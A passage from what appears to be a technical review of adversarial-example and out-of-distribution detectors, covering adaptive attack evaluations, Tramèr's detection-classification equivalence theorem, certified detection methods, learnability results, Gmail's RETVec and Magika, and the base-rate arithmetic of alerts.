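The last column follows from the others and from the classifier's clean accuracy of 92.5%. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the system accepts and correctly labels 48.7% of clean images. The attack succeeds on 31.5% of the images that the classifier first got right, or 29.1% of all images. Between 19.6% and 48.7% of all images are therefore accepted and correctly labeled when clean and also resist the attack. The lower figure applies if all the successfully attacked images are among the 48.7%, and the higher figure applies if none are. Under a stronger attack, the true values could be lower than these ranges.

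Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest raises the reported figure by 48 points, but rejecting inputs at random would raise it by 45. The stricter measure might barely improve, because its range ends at about 19% for the loosest threshold and begins at about 20% for the strictest. RLT beats random rejection by 16 to 20 points throughout, so some of what it learned still works under this attack. The four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked all scored below 50% at a false-alarm rate of 50%, which is worse than rejecting half of the inputs at random.

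Yun and colleagues do account for false alarms when they discuss how to choose a threshold. They pick the one with the highest product of accuracy on clean images and robust accuracy. In their example, which uses the one-step fixed attack, this gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. With the adaptive figures in the table, the same rule would select 50% from the four settings, and few systems would be usable if they rejected half of their good inputs.

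The measure also counts altered images that the classifier labels correctly without the detector's help. With an adversarially trained classifier, the reported robust accuracy is over 93% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A separate test that counts all altered images shows the detector's contribution more clearly. In that test, adding RLT raised a classifier's accuracy from 55.9% to 83.1%.

A false-alarm rate holds only for the kind of clean image used to set the threshold. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate rejected 78.8% of coarsely pixelated images and 35.0% of noisy ones. Resetting the threshold on images with the same defect brought both rates back to about 5%. Someone who wants protection against accidental damage needs to know about these false alarms as much as about the attacks.

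### Testing batches instead of single images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a whole batch of inputs differs from clean data, as Grosse and colleagues did in 2017. It combines two statistics. One compares how widely the classifier's features spread in the batch and in the clean data. The other compares how much each image's features vary when random noise is added to the image. USAD sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling images between the two sets, which keeps false alarms at about 5% of clean batches.

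The adaptive attack has a perturbation budget of 4/255 and raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic the detector uses. These are detection rates, in percent, for batches of CIFAR-10 images.

| Statistic | Fixed attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 100 | 18.6 | 61.4 |
| Response to noise | 48.6 | 38.8 | 91.4 |
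| Both (USAD) | 100 | 81.8 | 100 |

USAD's combined statistic holds up far better than either of its parts. An attack that suppresses one part may well disturb the other, which would be a real strength. But the combined statistic could also be harder to optimise. It is a squared distance measured in units of the normal variation between clean batches, so it can become very large for an attacked batch and outweigh the classifier's loss. Trying several relative weights for the statistic and the classifier's loss, and testing USAD on images made to evade only one of its parts, would help to separate these explanations.

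An attacker also has the much simpler option of sending fewer altered images. With a fixed attack and a batch of 50, USAD's detection rate fell from 100% to 35.0% when 80% of the images were clean. Feature spread alone still detected 77.8% of such batches, so the combination is not always the better choice.

### A warning sign in the number of steps

A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers usually stops working when the classifier is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts such a detector to the new classifier instead of training another from scratch. The paper tests the adapted detector with four attacks that target the classifier and detector together, all with a budget of 8/255 and a weight of 1 on each of the two losses. Its average AUROC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch.

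The separate attacks became weaker as they took more steps, although a longer search should not do worse. The one-step attack lowered the AUROC to 83.6%, the 20-step attack to 87.4% and the 100-step attack only to 91.2%. The 100-step attack was also weaker than the 20-step one against all four alternative versions of the detector, which suggests a problem with the attack or its objective. With fixed weights, the extra steps may have made the classifier's mistakes more confident and the images easier to detect.

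Another possible explanation is that the one-step attack may have produced more altered images that failed to fool the classifier, which the AUROC includes. Classifier accuracy under attack averaged 9%, but without a figure for each attack, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The evaluation also lacks tests with other loss weights or larger budgets, and it doesn't include a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The lead over training from scratch is therefore more informative than the absolute AUROC.

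### A second network trained against attacks

The signature-guided verifier has a better-supported test. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copy the classifier and train the copy, called the verifier, to recover the original label from images made to attack both networks. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. The signatures are patterns of internal activity typical of each class, used to help generate difficult training images.

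At a false-alarm rate of about 5.5% on CIFAR-10, 57.2% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. The results were similar for two attacks that the verifier had not trained on, at 57.5% and 57.1%. The same attack method got more than 99% of images past the softmax and energy detectors when it targeted their scores, and 99.8% past a verifier trained without attacks. These results make it unlikely that the attack simply failed. Leaving out the signatures lowered the share that got through to 51.1%, so the protection comes from the adversarial training.

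An L2 attack with a budget of 3.0 got past the verifier 95.6% of the time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a weakness against a different type of change, but the budget was also larger than a limit of 8/255 per value allows on a 32 × 32 colour image. Changing every value by 8/255 there gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so the L2 attacker could make any change within that limit and many others. On STL-10, whose original photographs are 96 × 96 pixels, the same limit allows an L2 distance of up to 5.2. If the test used full-size photographs, the L2 budget was comparatively small, which would help explain why only 37.6% of those images got through.

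The reported results are for images aimed at chosen wrong classes. An attacker who doesn't care which mistake the classifier makes could try all nine wrong classes on each image, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the detectors of Yin and colleagues. Results for several loss weights and larger L-infinity budgets would also help. Even without those results, the classifier's clean accuracy of 93% and the 57.2% of images that got through imply a robust accuracy of about 40% of all images, before any deduction for false alarms. That is close to what Tramèr and colleagues expect from an adversarially trained classifier with no detector.

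## What can be proved about detection

Unlike an attack, a proof can cover every change within a budget. Some proofs do this for one particular detector, but Tramèr proved more generally that anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a budget ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2 and never rejects an input.

### Building a classifier from a detector

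A system D either labels an input or rejects it, and d measures the distance between inputs. Under robust accuracy with detection, D succeeds on an input x with true label y if it labels x as y and either labels as y or rejects every other input within distance ε of x under d.

The new classifier K handles an input u in three steps:

1. Run D on u. If D gives a label, return that label.
2. If D rejects u, search for any input v within ε/2 of u that D accepts, and return D's label for v.
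3. If no such v exists, return a random label.

Suppose D succeeds on x, and an attacker moves x to some u at most ε/2 away. If D accepts u, its label must be y, because u is within ε of x. If D rejects u, the search in step 2 will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of u and D accepts x. The search may return a different input v, but

d(x, v) ≤ d(x, u) + d(u, v) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so v is also within ε of x. D must therefore either reject v or label it y, and the search returns only inputs that D accepts. K answers y in every case, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as D's robust accuracy with detection at ε. K also does at least as well as D on clean inputs, since it copies every label that D gives.

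For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with every clean input of class A at 0 and every clean input of class B at 10. D labels everything up to 2 as A and everything from 8 as B, and rejects the points in between. An attacker with a budget of 7 can move an A as far up as 7 or a B as far down as 3. In every case D either labels the moved input correctly or rejects it, so D is robust at ε = 7.

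K should then be robust at 3.5. If the attacker moves an A to 3.5, D rejects it and K searches from 0 to 7. The only accepted points there lie between 0 and 2, and D labels them all A. If the attacker moves a B to 6.5, K searches from 3 to 10 and finds only points labelled B.

At the point 5, the search would run from 1.5 to 8.5 and could return either label. An attacker with a budget of 3.5 can't reach that point, but one with a budget of 5 can reach it from both classes. No classifier that always has to answer can be robust at that budget, because the attacker can turn an A and a B into the same input. A detector can reject the shared point, which is why it can tolerate larger changes.

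The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as either 000 or 111. If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets a mixed string such as 011 and can tell there was an error. To recover the message, the receiver picks the closer of the two valid strings. This works after one flip but not after two, so the code detects up to two errors but corrects only one. K's search does the same job as picking the closest valid string.

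### Building a detector from a classifier

The construction also works in reverse, starting with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. For each input u, the detector searches within ε/2 of u for an input that the classifier labels differently. It rejects u if the search finds one and otherwise keeps the classifier's label.

Suppose the classifier is robust around x, and an attacker moves x to some u within ε that the new detector accepts with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of u. But the point halfway between x and u is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels it correctly because it is robust around x. This is a contradiction, so no such u exists. Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the argument requires a halfway point. One always exists under L2 and L-infinity, but may not when distance is a count of typos, because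 an odd number of edits can't be split in half.

This detector accepts a clean input only if the classifier is robust at that input, so it rejects many clean inputs, and its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If the 75.28% figure is accurate, the construction would give a detector with 75% robust accuracy at 16/255, but only about 75% clean accuracy.

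Both searches are extremely slow. Trying only the two extreme settings for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values would take more than 10⁹²⁴ runs. A certified classifier offers a faster approximation of the second search, because it comes with a calculation that can prove its label stays constant around an input. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) point out that rejecting every input without such a proof catches every adversarial example in the test set. This rule also rejects some clean inputs, including ones where the label is constant but the calculation is too crude to prove it.

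### Checking whether a detector's results are plausible

The theorem works as a plausibility check because robust classification has a longer record of careful testing than detection, so people have a better idea of which results to believe. Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but three common figures give a lower limit:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − ordinary errors − false alarms − misses

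The limit is conservative because an image counts twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. The limit holds only if the miss rate accounts for the worst attack within the budget.

Raghuram and colleagues reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4. The classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images, and the detector missed at most 19% of altered images at a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. By the theorem, K would then have a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% at an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

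The same detector's results on MNIST are even harder to believe. The budget there was 8.9, larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8 and stay within the budget, and no detector could correctly flag a real 8 as altered.

Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, including local intrinsic dimensionality, feature squeezing, the Mahalanobis score, and detectors by Raghuram, Miller, Jha, Yu and their respective colleagues, by Ma and Liu, and by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma. The last column gives the accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr could find at half the detector's budget. All accuracies are percentages.

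| Images | Detector | Budget | Detector's implied accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Extra class (Grosse) | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| MNIST | Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma) | L2, 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| MNIST | Raghuram | L2, 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | One detector per class (Yin) | L2, 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout (Feinman) | L2, 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
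| CIFAR-10 | Miller | L2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram | L2, 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Response to noise (Roth) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis (Lee) | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| ImageNet | Feature squeezing (Xu) | L2, 1.0 | 67 | 54 |
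| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 2/255 | 68 | 55 |
| ImageNet | Jha | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30 | 55 |
| ImageNet | Late patterns (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| ImageNet | Yu | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7 | 5 |

All of the 14 detectors except Roth's and Jha's imply a classifier better than any known at the time. Tramèr describes these 12 as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of them, but the classifier implied by Yu's detector is only two points ahead, and the one implied by the extra-class detector is four points ahead.

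Many of these papers also never claimed to stop every attack. Tramèr treated their results on fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance, because the papers often reported nothing else.

### What the comparison can't settle

The theorem leaves two possibilities: the detector is weaker than its tests suggest, or its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. Favouring the first requires believing that a slow robust classifier would be nearly as surprising as a fast one. Tramèr argues that it would be, because classifiers seem to lack data, not computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. K needs no more training data than D, and it does all its extra computing after training.

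This is a reasonable argument, though not a proof. For some artificial tasks, researchers have shown that robust classifiers exist but that no fast method can learn them. Tramèr doubts that classifying ordinary photographs is such a task, since people do it quickly and small changes don't fool them.

A result can pass the comparison and still be wrong. Roth's detector passes easily, but an adaptive attack later reduced its detection rate to zero. The comparison also rules out fewer claims as classifiers improve. The layer-comparing detector of Yun and colleagues has 7.5% ordinary errors, 5% false alarms and 0.7% misses against a fixed attack, which implies a robust accuracy of 86.8% at 8/255. That would have looked suspicious next to the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at 4/255. But Bunzel's top classifier scores 75.28% at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean inputs, so its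 score at 4/255 must lie between the two. A figure of 86.8% is therefore no longer clearly out of reach, although adaptive attacks easily showed that the detector falls far short of it.

Other results in the table still look too good. The Mahalanobis figure implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, which is more than the best current classifier achieves at the smaller budget of 8/255. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result implies 96% at 2/255, but none of the 98 robust classifiers in Bunzel's comparison for that dataset and distance gets more than about 95.2% right even on clean images. There is no equally recent figure for the Raghuram comparison, because the L2 ranking that Bunzel used has a budget of 0.5.

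The classifier records are also measured with attacks, so stronger attacks can lower them too. Bunzel's top entry uses MeanSparse, a step added to an adversarially trained network that removes small variations in its features. RobustBench, the public ranking from which Bunzel took the results, lists another MeanSparse classifier at 44.78% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under its standard attacks. An attack that approximates the gradient of the added step lowers this to 42.25%. The CIFAR-10 record may therefore be a few points too high.

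The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distances based on adversarial patches do not obey it. A patch is a block of pixels that the attacker can change completely, such as a sticker on a road sign, and its size is the area it covers. On a 32 × 32 image, an attacker could put a 5 × 5 patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner. Each step has size 25, but a single block covering both corners has size 1,024, the whole image. The two half-budget steps in the proof could therefore add up to far more than the full budget, so the theorem does not apply to patch detectors.

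Where the theorem applies, known limits on classifiers imply limits on detectors. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget. A detector for the same task must then have low robust accuracy with detection at twice that budget. Tramèr's text gives half that budget, which appears to be a slip. These results don't limit how well a detector can handle accidental errors.

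### How a certified detector works

Most certified detectors rely on interval bound propagation. This calculation starts with the range of values an attacker could choose for each pixel and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. To find a unit's highest possible value, the calculation uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights.

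Suppose an attacker can change each of two inputs, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3. A unit that computes 2a − 3b has a value between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. Most networks set negative values to zero, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.9. If the correct class's lowest possible logit at the last layer is above every other class's highest, no allowed change can alter the label.

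The ranges always include every value a unit can take, but they are often much too wide, because the calculation ignores the fact that units depend on the same inputs. If two units compute exactly the same thing and each lies between 0.1 and 0.5, their difference is always zero, but the calculation gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. The excess width grows with every layer, so a network needs special training to keep its ranges narrow, and that training reduces its accuracy.

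Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, add an "abstain" class to such a network and train both parts together. An image with true label y is safe from a wrong class k if every allowed change leaves

max( z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0

where z_a is the logit of the abstain class. Either the correct class or the abstain class has to beat k, and which one does so can differ from one change to another.

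To prove this, the method searches for a weighted average of the two gaps that never drops below zero, because at every point at least one gap must then be non-negative. Suppose that as an attack goes from no change (t = 0) to the full budget (t = 1), the first gap is 3 − 5t and the second is −1 + 4t. Each is negative for some t, but their average is 1 − t/2, which never drops below 0.5, so class k can't win at any point. Without the abstain class, the proof would fail for this image, because the correct class alone loses to k once t exceeds 0.6.

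Training combines three losses: one for clean images, one for correct labels under the worst allowed change, and one that counts either the correct label or abstention as correct under that change. On CIFAR-10, the certified error was below 63.63% at a budget of 8/255, so at least 36.37% of images were safe against every allowed attack. The network got 55.6% of clean images wrong. At 16/255, at least 32.1% of images were safe, and the network got 66.37% of clean images wrong.

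Tramèr compared these results with a certified classifier at half the perturbation size. He reports accuracies of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255 for the detector, and 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255 for the classifier. This is almost exactly what one would expect from the theorem if both methods were equally good. He takes it as further support for the view that classification is about twice as hard as detection with current techniques. But he accepts that the theorem is less informative about certified systems, because anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every point. The match could also be partly chance, since it rests on two comparisons between one pair of methods.

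*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several abstain classes because one may not cover every kind of altered image. In principle, a network with one more layer and a single abstain class could do the same, but the extra layer widens the ranges. In a small example with 400 points, the calculation failed to certify 13 points for a network with two abstain classes and 21 for a deeper network with one.

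Adding abstain classes helped only up to a point. With ten on CIFAR-10, a few of them caught nearly all the altered images, and the network did worse than with one. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this with a penalty for unused classes, and report that certified accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST. Their comparison under an ordinary attack is less reliable. It lists 63.63% as the attack's success rate against the earlier detector, but that is the certified error, which an actual attack may not reach. The new detector's 60.29% may therefore not be an improvement.

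These guarantees still sacrifice too much accuracy for most uses. A system that gets more than half of clean CIFAR-10 images wrong has little practical value, even though no attack within the budget can lower its accuracy much further. The detector must also be trained with the classifier, so nobody can add it to a finished one.

### Guarantees for unfamiliar inputs

A guarantee about unfamiliar inputs turns out to be much cheaper. The classifier doesn't have to label an altered picture of a chimpanzee correctly, only to stay unsure about it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use interval bounds to limit how confident a classifier can become anywhere near an unfamiliar image. In terms of the gaps between logits, the softmax probability of class k is

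p_k = 1 / Σₗ exp(zₗ − z_k)

so it can be high only if z_k is well above the other logits. Interval bounds limit these gaps. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, no class can have a probability above 1 / (1 + 9 × e⁻¹), or about 23%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the authors' CIFAR-10 classifier has a guaranteed limit of 22.7%, for any change of up to 0.01 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

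The training method, GOOD, is a form of outlier exposure that penalises the guaranteed upper limit on the classifier's confidence around a large set of unrelated images. Some of these show cats or trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence around them makes the classifier less sure about familiar images too. One version therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of unrelated images in each batch where that penalty is smallest.

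The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 classifiers with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and a budget of 0.01. ACET trains on altered outliers but provides no guarantee.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
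| GOOD, penalty on 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, penalty on all | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed figure and the attacked one. For GOOD with the full penalty, the two figures are nearly equal, so its worst case is about 54%. For ACET, it could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues put effort into their attacks but warn that the attacked figures may still be too high for some methods.

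GOOD is therefore provably better in the worst case than outlier exposure, which scored 11.0% under attack. But a guaranteed 54% is hardly better than guessing, and reaching it lowers the AUROC on unaltered images from 84.3% to 70.0%. Someone choosing a detector for CIFAR-10 might well prefer ACET's unproven 74.5%. The guarantee is much more useful when the unfamiliar data looks very different from the familiar data. With house numbers as the familiar data and a budget of 0.03, GOOD's guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 97.3%.

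Classification accuracy barely suffers in either case. The CIFAR-10 classifier keeps the 90.1% accuracy of ordinary training, while a classifier certified with the same kind of bounds against slightly smaller changes to familiar images reached 71.2%. This is probably because GOOD needs the output to be flat only around unfamiliar images, so the output can change sharply enough around familiar ones to separate the classes. For the same reason, GOOD gives no guarantee against the opposite attack, in which someone alters a stop sign so that the system rejects it.

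ProoD, from *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), leaves the classifier alone and adds a second network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar. Only this second network needs interval bounds. With K classes and the classifier's own probabilities p_C, the combined system computes

p(k | x) = q(x) · p_C(k | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

If the bounds show that q stays below some value q̄ for every allowed change, no class can have a probability above q̄ + (1 − q̄)/K. With ten classes and q̄ = 0.2, the limit is 28%, even if the attacker makes the main classifier completely certain.

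Accuracy doesn't change because the formula multiplies every class's probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the most probable class stays the same. A small certified network can therefore be paired with a large classifier that nobody could certify. The guarantee depends on the small network, though. If that network can't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, q̄ will be close to 1 and the limit will be useless. Like GOOD, ProoD covers altered unfamiliar images but not altered familiar ones.

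### When detection of unfamiliar data can be learned

GOOD and ProoD give a guarantee for each image they receive, but they don't guarantee how well they will do on kinds of unfamiliar data that nobody has collected. Learning theory addresses that question. In its standard framework, PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a problem is learnable if some algorithm is very likely to come close to the best possible rule once it has enough training examples. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) apply this framework to detectors trained only on familiar data in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They find a condition that any learnable case must meet, and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings.

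Learning can fail when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and all unfamiliar inputs fall in one of five stretches of length 2 (0 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on). If the designer knows which stretch it is, rejecting everything in it catches every unfamiliar input with a false-alarm rate of 20%, so the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

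Familiar examples don't show which stretch to reject. A detector that rejects the wrong one has 20% false alarms and misses every unfamiliar example, for an average error of 60%. Rejecting all five stretches, or none, gives 50%. No detector can do better than 50% in the worst case, and more familiar examples wouldn't help. Li and colleagues raised the same difficulty with their two bell curves, but this version applies to every detector, whichever score it uses.

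Detection is easier when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose unfamiliar inputs always fall outside the familiar range from 0 to 10, and the designer knows that the familiar range has no gaps. The detector can accept inputs between the smallest and largest examples it has seen and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with 99 examples it will reject an average of 2% of familiar ones. Fang and colleagues also give exact conditions under which detection can be learned in some practical settings, and use their theory to support several existing detection methods.

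Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier results too pessimistic because detectors often work reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a single number of examples must be enough for every case the theory allows, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the case. Several problems that are not uniformly learnable become learnable under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. For every learnable case, they provide an algorithm and estimate how many examples it needs.

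The difference matters if the familiar range can have gaps. Suppose it consists of an unknown number of separate stretches, with unfamiliar inputs between them. A detector could accept any input within some distance of a familiar example, and shrink that distance as it gets more examples. A few hundred examples might be plenty for three stretches, but with a thousand stretches, most would contain no example and the detector would reject good inputs from them. For any given number of stretches, some number of examples is enough, but no single number is enough for all of them. A designer who doesn't know how varied the familiar data is therefore can't tell in advance how much of it to collect.

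## Guards in use outside the laboratory

Companies publish little about how well their guards perform in everyday use. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, note how hard it is to find a working system that researchers may openly test. The figures companies do publish usually come from private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. Google has published more than most companies about Gmail, whose filters must handle deliberately altered text.

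### A typo-resistant encoder in Gmail

Google (2023) lists several tricks for evading text classifiers, including lookalike characters, invisible characters and stuffing a message with extra keywords. Google responded with RETVec, an encoder, which is the part of a text classifier that turns words into numbers. RETVec replaced the earlier encoder in Gmail's spam classifier. Because it is built into the model, it can't be attached to a finished classifier, unlike the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues.

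RETVec's encoder writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits and reads up to 16 characters per word, so each word becomes 384 zeros and ones (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *RETVec*). A small network then compresses these to 256 numbers. It was trained on pairs of variants of the same word, most of them with random typos, and learned to give both variants similar numbers. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" should therefore look almost the same to the classifier. RETVec doesn't pick words from a fixed list, so it can't replace a rare name with a common word, which is how the word recogniser lost accuracy on paraphrases.

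On Google's internal spam data, with the false-alarm rate held at 0.80%, RETVec raised the detection rate by about 0.51 points and caught 38% of the spam that the earlier version missed. These figures imply that the share of missed spam fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%. Google's announcement calls the 38% an improvement in the "spam detection rate", which is easy to misread because that rate was already near 99%. The announcement also reports 19.4% fewer false positives and 83% less use of Google's AI chips. The reduced chip use may have mattered as much as the extra spam caught.

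RETVec looks much weaker under laboratory attacks. Bursztein and colleagues ran three of them, including the one by Pruthi and colleagues, on a small news-topic classifier. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 51.7% with RETVec, and from 89.8% to 25.8% with SentencePiece, a common word-piece encoder. The attacks search for a damaging typo to introduce into each text, while Google's data contains spam from real spammers, few of whom may have searched that hard. Neither publication gives figures on how spammers adapted to RETVec after Google introduced it.

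### A weak component in a larger filter

Gmail also checks attachments for malware. Running every detailed scanner on every file would be too slow, so a classifier called Magika identifies the file type and sends the file to a suitable scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's figure that Magika allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. But its designers hadn't built it to resist deliberate deception, and Google had published the parameters Gmail was using. Anyone who downloaded the model could therefore attack it with perfect knowledge, which many people consider an unrealistic assumption.

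With Gmail's permission, and without targeting real users, Nasr and colleagues misled Magika in 90% of cases by making small changes to malicious files. They also showed that files altered this way could get through the whole Gmail pipeline. They then developed a hardened version of Magika, which Gmail now uses. Attacks on it succeeded only 20% of the time, even when they changed about four times as many bytes. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't know a small set of secrets that Google keeps.

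The number of changed bytes measures difficulty here, but it doesn't limit the attacker as a perturbation budget on images does. An image budget assumes that a person would notice a larger change. A malicious file only has to keep working, and its author can change a thousand bytes as freely as ten. The 20% is therefore not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make attacks hard enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

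### What attackers do instead of computing gradients

Researchers carried out the attack on Magika, and attacks from outside research are harder to find. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers examined a small part of the remainder and found evasion techniques known for decades. Their project page includes screenshots of 100 of the evasive pages.

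These findings fit the view that actual attackers use simple tactics, but the sample could not have revealed every kind of attack because it contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who used gradients well would push the detector towards a confident wrong answer, and the page would never reach the experts. The incident database has a similar gap, since someone who gets past a filter unnoticed has no reason to report it. The slides of Apruzzese and colleagues end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

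In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past detectors they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit, so they may have done a lot of work that the query count doesn't reflect. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of them gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

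*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect intruders in network traffic, because outsiders can't see or query the model and because the traffic measurements it uses constrain one another. Simple changes made blindly are the more practical threat. Nasr and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples are rarely an attacker's easiest option, but present Magika as a case where they were easier than disguising malware in the usual ways.

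Results against weak attackers are therefore more relevant than they seem in the adaptive tests. Apruzzese and colleagues say that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Sorting 9,000 uncertain pages in a month means about 290 a day. How much of such work is useful depends on how common attacks are. If r is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are genuine is

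r · d / ( r · d + (1 − r) · f )

The earlier example had a 95% detection rate, a 5% false-alarm rate and one attack per 1,000 inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 good inputs, which makes 4,995 false alerts. The table covers other settings for the same 100,000 inputs.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Genuine share |
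|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

If a person needs two minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row takes 170 hours, of which about three go to real attacks. A reviewer who sees 53 false alerts for every genuine one may well start dismissing alerts too quickly. If reviewers wrongly dismissed a third of the genuine alerts, the system would stop 63 attacks instead of 95. Rusert's attack on text detectors makes this worse by setting off false alarms on purpose, with little effort from the attacker.

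Many operators would do better with the last row than the first. The last row misses half the attacks, but its 150 alerts are few enough for someone to check. Most published results for unfamiliar data use a false-alarm rate of 5%, so they don't show how a detector would perform at 0.1%, and the AUROC doesn't show this either.

Spam is easier to filter than rarer kinds of bad messages because it is common. If half of 100,000 messages were spam, Gmail's error rates would produce about 49,600 true alerts and 400 false ones, and the filter could act without a reviewer. If only one message in a thousand were bad, the same error rates would produce about 99 true alerts and 799 false ones.

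Running a second detector on the flagged inputs can help. If it also had a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90 true alerts and 250 false ones would remain. But two detectors tend to flag the same inputs, so the gain would be smaller.

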